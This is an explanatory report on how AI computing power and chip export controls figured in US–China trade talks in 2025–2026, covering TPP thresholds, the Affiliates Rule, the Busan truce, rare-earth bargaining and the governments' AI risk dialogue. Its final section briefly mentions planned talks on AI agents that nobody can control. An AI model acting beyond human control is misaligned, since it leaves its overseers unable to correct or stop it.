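# AI Computing Power in US–China Trade Talks: The Security Risks Raised and the Agreements Reached

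## Background: AI chips, export controls and the negotiating channels

Since 2025 the United States and China have bargained over tariffs, rare earths, farm goods and technology. Over the same period Washington has restricted China's access to the specialised chips that supply most of the computing power behind advanced artificial intelligence (AI). American officials defend the restrictions on national security grounds, while Beijing has treated them as an attack on China's economic rise. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and later extended it to 10 January 2027. Accounts differ on how far the truce covers chip policy.

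### Compute: training a model and running it

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Most of it is in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of chips wired together. A current AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train a model, a developer passes text, images or code through it, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the model, also called inference, applies the weights to a new request without changing them.

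By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Running it takes about two per weight for each token it reads or writes. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A thousand-token reply from the same model takes only about 2 × 10¹⁴, but the total becomes significant when millions of people use the model all day or when it works for hours on a single task.

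More compute helps both in training an AI model and in running it. During training, developers can build a larger model, use more data and run more experiments that fail. Once the model is trained, they can serve more users, let it reason longer about each problem and run more copies in parallel. Compute is not enough by itself, because data, engineers and methods also matter, and a better method can get the same result from fewer chips. But a government can count chips and stop them at a border more easily than it can restrict ideas.

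American policy has addressed both stages. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, argued that China wanted advanced chips for the "development and deployment" of AI models with military uses. Under President Joe Biden, BIS also wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered large clusters of chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private). The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and rescinded it in November 2026, so the controls now apply to the hardware and access to it, but no longer to the finished model.

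### Tariffs, export controls and licences

A tariff is a tax on imports, which raises the price of goods but still lets importers bring them in. An export control forbids sellers to send listed goods, software or technology abroad, or to certain users, without a government licence. In the United States, the power to impose these controls comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the act covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, so an American chip in a Malaysian warehouse is still subject to US rules.

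A licence is permission for a particular transaction. According to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces US trade rules, an exporter of AI chips must file a purchase order and state the shipment's total processing power, and BIS will generally license no more than the quantity on the order. Officials weigh each application under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review. A presumption of denial makes a control close to a ban, while a generous policy makes it closer to a registration scheme. An administration can change the policy without changing the list of controlled goods.

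Governments routinely bargain over tariffs. After the Busan meeting, Trump told reporters that he had halved a 20% tariff imposed over China's role in the fentanyl trade. Fortune (2025) reported that this lowered the average US tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%. Export controls, by contrast, are justified by what the buyer might do with the item, and if that danger is real, no amount of soybean purchases offsets it. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, took this position in September 2026, saying that the American side had taken "off the table" all the export controls "that are national security issues" (The Korea Times, *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*, 2026).

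In practice, security controls and trade bargaining have overlapped. USTR's *Request for Comments on the Scope and Operation of a Mechanism* (2026), issued by Greer's own office, describes Trump's 2025 tariffs as resting on "economic and national security grounds". China answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets, motors and weapons, and then bargained with those controls. The United States suspended one of its own export controls at Busan. The negotiators also did not have full control over the tariffs, because the Supreme Court struck down a core part of them. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports that the two sides appear to have agreed in May 2026 on how Washington would restore them. American officials' claim that security controls stand outside trade bargaining therefore has to be checked against the record in each case.

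### How the rules measure a chip

BIS needs a number to decide which chips to control, and the number it chose is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and such steps make up most AI arithmetic. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count each step as two operations. TPP is therefore the data sheet's figure for trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length (size) of the numbers being multiplied. Chips generally process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a chip gets about the same TPP at either length. In the regulation's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second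 at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

Two Nvidia chips show the range. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the H20, which Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market, about 148 trillion:

- H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- H20: 148 × 16 ≈ 2,370

Both speeds are for "dense" matrices, tables of numbers in which the chip processes every entry. Nvidia also advertises a speed about twice as high for the H100 on "sparse" matrices, where the chip can skip some of the zeros. BIS counts only the dense speed, so calculating TPP from the sparse one gives about double the value that applies under the rule.

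The strictest category of data-centre chip starts at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. It also includes chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres) is 5.92 or more, which stops designers from avoiding the limit by dividing the same computing power among smaller chips. A lower category starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the rules, and its TPP is about 30 points below the 2,400 threshold. The Trump administration nevertheless stopped its export to China for a time in 2025.

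Ten thousand H100s running at full rated speed would finish the 6 × 10²⁴ operations needed to train the model above in about a week, while ten thousand H20s would need about 47 days. Both times would be longer in practice because real data centres fall well short of rated speed. A buyer can make up for weak chips by using more of them, so some rules use aggregate TPP, the TPP of all the chips added together. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. Matching that total takes about 6,700 H20s, which need more electricity and cabling and lose efficiency because there are so many of them.

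TPP measures only a chip's arithmetic performance. How well a chip runs a large model often depends as much on how quickly it can fetch the model's weights from memory, and two chips with the same TPP can differ widely in that speed. BIS controls high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need, under a separate entry, but that entry does not cover memory already packaged with a processor. A chip can therefore have a low TPP and still run large models well.

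### The 2022 and 2023 controls

The present system dates from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the sale to China of advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, items for supercomputers, and equipment for making advanced semiconductors. It also limited American citizens' and companies' support for such work. BIS cited China's military modernisation and surveillance. It said that advanced chips and supercomputers help in developing weapons of mass destruction and other advanced weapons, and that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of those weapons. In October 2023 BIS rewrote the tests for controlled chips, extended the controls to many more countries to close off indirect routes, and set a presumption of denial for chips bound for China. It said it wanted to avoid undue interference with ordinary commerce. Companies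 complained in their comments that the 2022 rule was so complex that many firms would either break it unknowingly or refuse lawful sales to be safe. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign producers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. The Trump administration has kept most of this structure, although it later opened a licensing route to China for Nvidia's H200, a far stronger chip than the H20.

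Country Group D:5, one of two lists that determine whom the controls cover, is the US government's list of destinations under an American arms embargo. China is on it, along with Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the chip rules usually add Macau by name. Under the 2023 rule, BIS also applies the presumption of denial to any firm that is headquartered in a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is, even if the chips are going somewhere else. For this purpose, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.

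The Entity List names companies, institutes and individuals that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send them items that would not otherwise require one. The United States added Huawei, China's leading maker of telecommunications equipment and now of AI chips, in 2019. Listed firms could avoid the restrictions by using subsidiaries that were not on the list, so in September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed firms. This "affiliates rule" is the export control that the United States suspended at Busan. China keeps comparable lists, including an "unreliable entity list" that names American companies.

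### Who negotiates

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American team, which includes Greer. Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the Chinese team, which includes Li Chenggang, the senior trade negotiator at the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). According to USTR, the two teams met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur in the months before Busan, and then in Paris and Seoul before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. An eighth round followed in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of trade council* (2026).

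The same people have also handled talks on AI. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* describes a September session in New York at which Bessent and He agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks. Greer, who attended, said export controls were not on the agenda for that part of the talks. This was a change from May 2024, when Chinese negotiators in Geneva tied progress on AI safety to removing the chip controls, according to former Biden officials.

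The two presidents also held talks themselves, meeting in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. A fourth meeting of the year was expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The presidents can settle issues that their officials cannot, but much of what they discuss is made public only in one side's summary.

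In China, MOFCOM both conducts trade talks and runs export controls, so one ministry can make an offer and carry it out. In the United States, BIS writes the controls, while Treasury and USTR negotiate. These roles overlap, though. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Bessent's Treasury Department and the State Department helped draft the chip restrictions of November 2026. Bessent's Chinese counterparts then protested against those restrictions.

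Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to create the Board of Trade, which China calls the Trade Council, as a standing forum for the two governments to manage trade in "non-sensitive" goods. USTR defines these as goods that raise few if any national security concerns, which leaves advanced chips outside the board's remit. The board's main business so far is a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods from each side. Greer expects the list to include consumer and low-tech products from China and energy, farm and medical products from the United States.

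### Four kinds of outcome

Talks like these produce results of very different strength, but press reports tend to call them all "agreements". Four terms help distinguish them.

A **joint commitment** is an undertaking that both governments acknowledge. The firmest kind is a single text issued by both, but more often each side publishes its own statement, and the commitment covers only what the two statements share. For example, both governments announced in September 2026 that they would open a channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet on "super intelligence", while CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes the Chinese statement as a single page with little detail. The two sides may also use the same word without agreeing on its meaning. Liu (2026), a China specialist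 at the Council on Foreign Relations, found this with "stability", which both governments claimed in their accounts of the May summit.

In a **reciprocal suspension**, each side stops applying one of its own measures for a fixed time, on the understanding that the other will do the same. Neither side gives up its measure or concedes that it was wrong, and the measure takes effect again when the period ends unless someone acts. The Busan truce consists largely of such suspensions. According to *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), a fact sheet in which the White House gives only the US account, China would suspend the rare-earth controls it announced on 9 October 2025, and the United States would suspend the affiliates rule for one year from 10 November.

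A government can make or reverse a **unilateral decision** without another government's consent. On 16 November 2026, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, BIS released a rule that requires licences for providing large amounts of compute to Chinese companies anywhere in the world. The National Law Review (2026) describes it as the first extension of the chip controls from shipments to remote use. Decisions that loosen controls can also be unilateral. Washington chose to license the H200, and Beijing let only a few Chinese firms buy it, in capped quantities.

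An **oral understanding** is something that one party says the other accepted, or that officials treat as settled, without a published text. It is the hardest of the four to assess. Trump said after Busan that he and Xi had discussed sales of American chips, but the White House's list of American actions includes nothing about those sales and no promise to refrain from new export controls. Yet Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in a Korea Times article on chip controls that Chinese officials regard any new control as a violation of the Busan agreement. He thought Beijing had probably sought assurances on this at the September summit. The statements the two governments issued afterwards did not mention export controls.

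## What the trade talks settled about chips, 2025–2026

Washington and Beijing have held eight rounds of talks and four meetings between their presidents without publishing a joint limit on AI chips or an American promise to sell them. The United States made narrower concessions in 2025 while bargaining for Chinese rare earths, relaxing three export controls it had imposed earlier that year: on chip-design software, on Nvidia's H20 chip and on the affiliates of listed companies. The main chip controls of 2022 and 2023 stayed in place.

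### Geneva, London and the H20

China brought rare earths into the dispute in April 2025, when it put export controls on seven of them after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Exporters then needed a licence from MOFCOM, which could speed up or slow approvals without changing any rule. Some carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks.

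Washington tightened its own controls in the same month. On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed this six days later in a securities filing, which said officials were concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Because the H20 complied with the published limits, the new requirement closed a market that the company had thought was open. BIS could impose the requirement without publishing a rule because the regulations let it notify a supplier directly.

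The Geneva talks ended on 12 May 2025 with a joint statement. Each side cut its tariffs on the other by 115 percentage points, 24 of them for only 90 days. China also agreed to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had adopted since 2 April, which the US government understood to include the rare-earth controls. The statement contained no American commitment on chips.

Within weeks each government was accusing the other of breaking the deal. American officials complained that China was issuing rare-earth licences too slowly. MOFCOM objected to BIS guidance, issued the day after the joint statement, which warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could breach US export rules. In late May Washington also restricted sales to China of chip-design software, most of which comes from three suppliers.

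Negotiators met again in London on 9 and 10 June and agreed on a "framework" for carrying out the Geneva terms, but did not publish it. Trump wrote on social media that China would supply magnets and rare earths up front. MOFCOM said on 27 June that China would approve eligible applications to export controlled items and that the United States would cancel a series of restrictive measures. In the first days of July the software suppliers announced that Washington had lifted its restrictions. This was the first time in these talks that the United States had withdrawn an export control as part of an exchange, although the control was little more than a month old and Washington had imposed it during the quarrel over rare earths.

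On 14 July Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it of licences to sell its H20 chip in China again. Neither the Geneva statement nor MOFCOM's summary of the London framework mentions the H20, so the reversal was formally a unilateral American decision. Only American officials described it as part of a bargain. Chinese companies gained less from it than they might have, because Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July over suspected security flaws in the chip and later discouraged companies from buying it.

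### The Affiliates Rule and China's October controls

BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the rule extended a listed parent's licence requirements to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. It covered owners on the Entity List, a separate list of military end users, and parts of the Treasury's sanctions list. If a company's listed owners faced different restrictions, the strictest applied, even if the owner subject to them held a smaller stake.

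The test adds together the stakes held by listed companies. In an example from The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, a company falls under the rule because two Entity List companies own 30% and 20% of it. Control alone does not trigger the rule, so it does not cover a company that a listed company runs through board seats but owns only 40% of. No published list names all the companies affected, so exporters have to research who owns their customers. An exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence.

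The Affiliates Rule changed little for the most powerful AI chips, because the 2023 controls already covered Chinese-owned companies everywhere, listed or not. It mattered more for goods outside those controls, such as weaker chips, components and machine parts, which a listed company's subsidiary could otherwise buy freely. Washington made a real concession when it later suspended the rule, but the suspension did not give Chinese companies access to the chips at the centre of the AI dispute.

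On 9 October China announced much wider controls on rare earths and on materials for lithium batteries. Under the rare-earth controls, a company in a third country would have needed Chinese permission to export certain goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. MOFCOM also planned to review case by case any supply for making advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses. These controls followed the pattern of the American ones and targeted the same industry. Trump responded by threatening an additional 100% tariff.

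### What the Busan truce suspended

Both governments acknowledge the central exchange at Busan, in which Washington paused the Affiliates Rule and Beijing paused its controls of 9 October. According to Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*, a Greek report that draws on the Financial Times, MOFCOM's own document, published after the summit, confirmed both suspensions for one year and a mutual pause in port fees and related measures against shipping.

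The two sides differ over the older Chinese controls. The White House said China had committed to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. Fortune (2025) reported that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which Washington regarded as in effect removing the controls Beijing had imposed in April 2025 and October 2022. A general licence lets a company make repeated shipments without applying each time, but the issuing authority can refuse, limit or withdraw it, and the underlying control remains law. Much of the later argument over whether China has kept its word comes from this difference between licensing exports and repealing the controls.

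In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States in retaliation for the Biden administration's expanded chip controls. On 9 November 2025, MOFCOM also suspended this ban until 27 November 2026, along with stricter checks on the final users of graphite, according to The Business Times' *China suspends ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony to US*. Washington did not withdraw the chip controls that had provoked the ban.

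Trump and Xi's meeting in Busan produced no agreement on chip exports. Trump said that Nvidia would talk to China about exports, but that his own discussion with Xi had not covered the most advanced chips. The White House list, as summarised in Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*, includes two Chinese commitments that affect the chip industry but are unrelated to AI computing power. China would end investigations of American semiconductor companies and let trade resume from the Chinese factories of Nexperia, a Dutch-based chipmaker.

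### Beijing and Washington: controls outside the agenda

Before Trump travelled to Beijing in May 2026, Greer ruled out bargaining over export controls. "The Chinese always raise these things," he said in an April interview, but he added that the American government decides on the controls for itself (Semafor, *Greer*, 2026). After the summit, he said the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting" (The Standard, *Chip export controls not major topic in China talks*).

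Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, nonetheless spoke briefly to the two presidents during a session with American business leaders, according to ABC Color's *Greer dice que los semiconductores no se trataron durante la cumbre* (2026), a Paraguayan report on the same interview. By then Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, which the Trump administration had approved for China in December 2025, but Nvidia had not delivered any. Greer said the purchases were China's "sovereign decision". The obstacle to those sales was now in Beijing rather than Washington, which left American negotiators with less to offer.

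Rare earths stayed on the agenda because the Busan promise had not resolved the issue. The White House announced in May that China would address American concerns about shortages of certain rare earths, but MOFCOM's summary of the summit did not mention the subject, as The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026) points out. Greer conceded that China was sometimes slow to process licences, but he gave Beijing a passing mark and called the truce solid.

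The Washington summit in September followed the same pattern. In The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28*, Greer described advanced American chips as "crown jewels" that were outside the negotiations. The White House said the two governments were still working on rare-earth shortages and aimed to return shipments to appropriate levels, as summarised in Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*. Xi spoke of a "new trade arrangement" and called it good news for industry in both countries, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026).

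Beijing's silence on export controls was new. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told The Korea Times that Xi had regularly raised the controls with Biden, and he attributed the change to China's growing confidence in its own chips. Paul Triolo, the consultant who thought Beijing had sought private assurances, offered another explanation in the same article, saying that both governments face domestic pressure not to appear to concede anything, so neither would admit to progress if there were any. The public record is consistent with both explanations and does not rule out an oral understanding about new controls. Later events suggest that Beijing believed it had one.

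Bessent announced on 24 September that the two governments had extended the truce to 10 January 2027. The extension prolonged the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, an export control with a security purpose. Greer's statement that national security controls were "off the table" is accurate for advanced chips, but not for everything that BIS controls on security grounds.

### Shenzhen: new curbs, then no breakthrough

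Each government issued its own legal act to carry out the extension. BIS issued a final rule on 5 November, effective 9 November, that kept the Affiliates Rule suspended through 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). MOFCOM extended its suspension of the October 2025 rare-earth controls the same month. The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November.

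Three days later BIS released the November 2026 rule on compute for Chinese companies, due to take effect on the 19th, the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), MOFCOM replied that the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents. No published text from Busan, Beijing or Washington contains an American promise not to issue such a rule. MOFCOM was either interpreting a general commitment to stability as a freeze on new controls or relying on something the presidents had said in private.

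The timing also exposed a dispute within the administration. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, an aggregator's summary of press reports, Trump said on the day of the rule's release that one would not want to "insult China" just before arriving there. American media had reported that he was putting off tougher chip limits. Bessent, who as chief trade negotiator had the most to gain from a quiet summit, had complained a week earlier that the Commerce Department was too slow in restricting exports of certain Nvidia chips.

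Neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor China's readout mentioned chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Trump spoke about them only on Fox News, where he suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once better ones had replaced them. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reports that China's readout also left out rare earths and the truce itself, and that rare-earth shipments are far below their level before the trade war. The presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", a phrase they had already adopted in May. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Xi said the two sides should manage disagreements they could not resolve at once and keep them from escalating.

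### The position on 4 December 2026

The extension covers the Affiliates Rule, which is suspended but remains in the regulations. BIS can reinstate it without further notice, and it will return automatically in January if nobody acts. Sources differ by a day on the date. Crowell & Moring says the suspension runs through 10 January, while The National Law Review says the rule takes effect that day.

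China has also kept its minerals ban on hold. On 24 November, three days before the suspension was due to lapse, MOFCOM announced that the suspension would continue from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). The suspension therefore outlasts the rest of the truce by 17 days, as it did in the original arrangement. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China had extended a suspension and had not dismantled its system. The general licensing requirements remain, as does a separate prohibition on exports to American military users or for military purposes.

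| Date | Measure | Kind of outcome | Who says so | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | US licence requirement for the H20 | Unilateral decision | Nvidia, in a securities filing | Sales to China allowed again under licence from July 2025 |
| 12 May 2025 | Geneva: tariff cuts; China to lift non-tariff countermeasures | Joint commitment, single text | Both governments | Later truces took over the tariff terms; no commitment on chips |
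| June–July 2025 | London: Chinese export approvals for an end to US restrictions, including those on chip-design software | Joint commitment, text unpublished | Trump and MOFCOM, separately | US software restrictions gone; China's April 2025 controls remain |
| 14 July 2025 | Return of H20 sales to China | Unilateral decision; US officials called it part of an exchange | Nvidia, Lutnick, Bessent | No Chinese text confirms an exchange |
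| 30 October 2025 | Busan: pause in the Affiliates Rule and in China's October rare-earth controls | Reciprocal suspension | The White House; MOFCOM, as reported by Euro2day | Both pauses run to 10 January 2027 |
| 9 November 2025 | Pause in China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | China's part of the Busan truce | MOFCOM, as reported by The Business Times | Pause runs to 27 January 2027; ban on military users in force |
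| May 2026 | Beijing: China to address rare-earth shortages | One side's fact sheet | The White House, as reported by The Express Tribune | Washington says supplies still fall short |
| 24 September 2026 | Extension of the truce to 10 January 2027 | Spoken announcement, then separate legal acts by each side | Bessent, BIS, MOFCOM | In force |
| 25 September 2026 | National security controls "off the table" | One official's spoken account | Greer, in The Korea Times | No published text |
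| 16 November 2026 | Licences for large-scale compute for Chinese companies | Unilateral decision | BIS | Countermeasures threatened by MOFCOM |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen: plan for "strategic stability" | One side's readout | China, as reported by CNA | Plan still to be drawn up; nothing on chips or rare earths |

Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on the German investor site aktiencheck.de, reports, citing the South China Morning Post, that the agenda covers trade, AI regulation and Taiwan, and that tariffs are the most likely area for a result. If the truce lapses on 10 January, China's wider rare-earth controls return, along with a 24% tariff on American goods, port fees for ships linked to the United States, and sanctions on American companies.

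Washington meanwhile announced plans in late November for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* describes this as in line with what China had previously accepted, but American officials warned that they could double the tariff if the talks collapsed. On 30 November Beijing announced worldwide export controls on certain advanced robots and their components, which take effect on 29 December. The same day three American departments and agencies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China and accused Beijing of having "weaponised" its rare-earth supplies.

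### Should Washington trade security controls?

Two members of Trump's cabinet said openly that H20 sales had been part of the trade negotiations. On 15 July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, told CNBC that the administration had "put that in the trade deal with the magnets", referring to the return of H20 sales. Bessent told Bloomberg Television the same day that the H20 had been a "negotiating chip" in Geneva and London. A month earlier he had told senators that chips were not being exchanged for rare earths.

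Lutnick also gave a commercial reason. China would get a chip several grades below Nvidia's best, and its developers would keep building with American technology. If that reason was enough by itself, Washington used the link to magnets to get something in return for a decision it would have made anyway. The administration was willing to describe a security control as something it had traded, but the officials' remarks do not establish which consideration came first.

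Critics of such exchanges base their argument on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which declares it US policy to use export controls "only to the extent necessary" for certain purposes. These include restricting exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of American security, and significantly furthering US foreign policy. The critics argue that if the H20 was dangerous in a Chinese supercomputer in April, a supply of magnets did not make it safer in July, and that if it was not dangerous, the April restriction lacked the basis officials had claimed for it.

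The foreign policy clause weakens this argument. An administration can say that securing critical minerals is a foreign policy goal, and the act does not forbid weighing one security risk against another. Kelley Drye & Warren's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that Section 1762 of the act exempts BIS from the usual duties to consult the public and to delay a rule's effect. The section also excludes the ordinary route for challenging an agency's decision in court, which makes a legal challenge harder. The act therefore leaves an administration a good deal of room to bargain, and doing so is more likely to make its security case less persuasive than to be blocked in court.

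Washington asks companies to turn down sales and allies to copy its controls because, it says, the security danger is real. The Match Act, which senators have attached to the annual defence bill, would require Japan and the Netherlands to align more closely with American limits on chipmaking equipment. Such alignment is harder to ask for after American officials have described a chip control as a bargaining tool. The handling of the Affiliates Rule also weakens Washington's case. According to Crowell & Moring, BIS gave no substantive reason for the latest extension beyond the need to continue the earlier one. BIS did not claim that listed companies had become less likely to buy through their subsidiaries.

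Critics also argue that a government that trades away one control will face demands for more. The record on this is mixed. Xi was already pressing for the removal of chip controls under Biden, before Washington had traded any away, so bargaining did not create the demand. But Beijing's complaints have changed. It used to object to the controls as an attack on China's rise, and since Busan it has objected to new ones as breaches of a deal, which it interprets very broadly. According to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*, the grievances since Busan that MOFCOM listed on 1 December included the November rule, Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, draft rules on American investment abroad and more than 20 measures by the US telecommunications regulator. Trump's reluctance to "insult China" before a summit suggests that such complaints can delay a control, though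 they did not stop the November rule.

That rule also did not bring the retaliation some expected. Triolo had predicted Beijing would answer any new control with wider restrictions on rare earths. Instead, eight days after the rule's release, MOFCOM extended its suspension of the minerals ban. The robot controls came later, and Beijing justified them on grounds of its own national security. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, thought bringing back the rare-earth controls would destroy the truce, which may be why China has held them in reserve. By 4 December, Washington had shown that it could tighten chip controls during the truce without losing the suspensions it had bargained for, though less than three weeks is a short test.

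One argument for trading chip controls for minerals is that both affect national security. American officials treat mineral supply as a national security priority because semiconductors, satellites and weapons depend on it. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony. On this view, a government that refuses on principle to make the trade may end up less secure. Greer said in April 2026 that Washington had "always known" about China's leverage. The same Straits Times article says China's export controls helped make Washington back down in 2025.

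Supporters can also argue that Washington gave up little. The three controls it relaxed were between five weeks and about three months old, and they did not include the limits on the strongest chips. In return, China suspended its October controls, which could have disrupted manufacturing far beyond the United States. But if new controls can be traded for concessions, officials have a reason to impose them for use in the next round of talks, and outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a control is meant to protect security or to be bargained away.

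Washington also received less than it announced. It has had to raise rare-earth supply again at successive summits since Busan, and it now says that Beijing has not kept its promise to ease supplies, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The prohibition on military users that Glaser described also weakens the security argument. The suspensions help civilian manufacturers and the wider economy, but they do not permit sales to military buyers, whose needs give the minerals much of their strategic importance. From 1 January 2027, American defence companies may no longer obtain magnets from China in any case, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami*.

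## What the two governments agreed about AI risks and military use

While the dispute over chips continued, Washington and Beijing reached several agreements about AI itself. In September 2026 both announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue. In November Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed on a human role in military decisions, but the written statements after their meeting did not include it. None of these agreements limits the computing power either country may use.

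### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments had discussed AI before Trump returned to office. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open official talks, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. The two governments issued separate summaries and no joint statement. The White House said its officials had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, while Beijing said its officials had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI. They held no second round before Biden left office.

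Biden and Xi made a more definite commitment in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment is narrow, because a president who orders a launch in response to a false warning from an AI system has still made the decision himself. It also required little of Washington, because the Biden administration had already made the same principle US policy in 2022. But it is a useful standard for judging the 2026 agreements, because it concerns one identifiable decision and both sides acknowledged it in writing.

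### AI enters the trade talks

AI returned to the presidents' agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). His statement gave no date, agenda or participants for the dialogue. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, collected specialists' views of the visit in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. The collection's introduction referred to the "uncertain promise" of the newly announced channels.

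The talks began four months later as part of a trade negotiation. He Lifeng met Bessent and Greer in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a reprint of a Xinhua report, ended with one sentence on AI. On 24 September a MOFCOM spokesman called the talks the two sides' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva talks of 2024 had taken place outside that mechanism.

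At the New York meetings, Treasury Secretary Bessent pressed mainly for an emergency line between the two governments, which some compared to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, according to Berkowitz's (2026) Axios report, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The subjects he listed for later sessions included how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by operating websites and other software.

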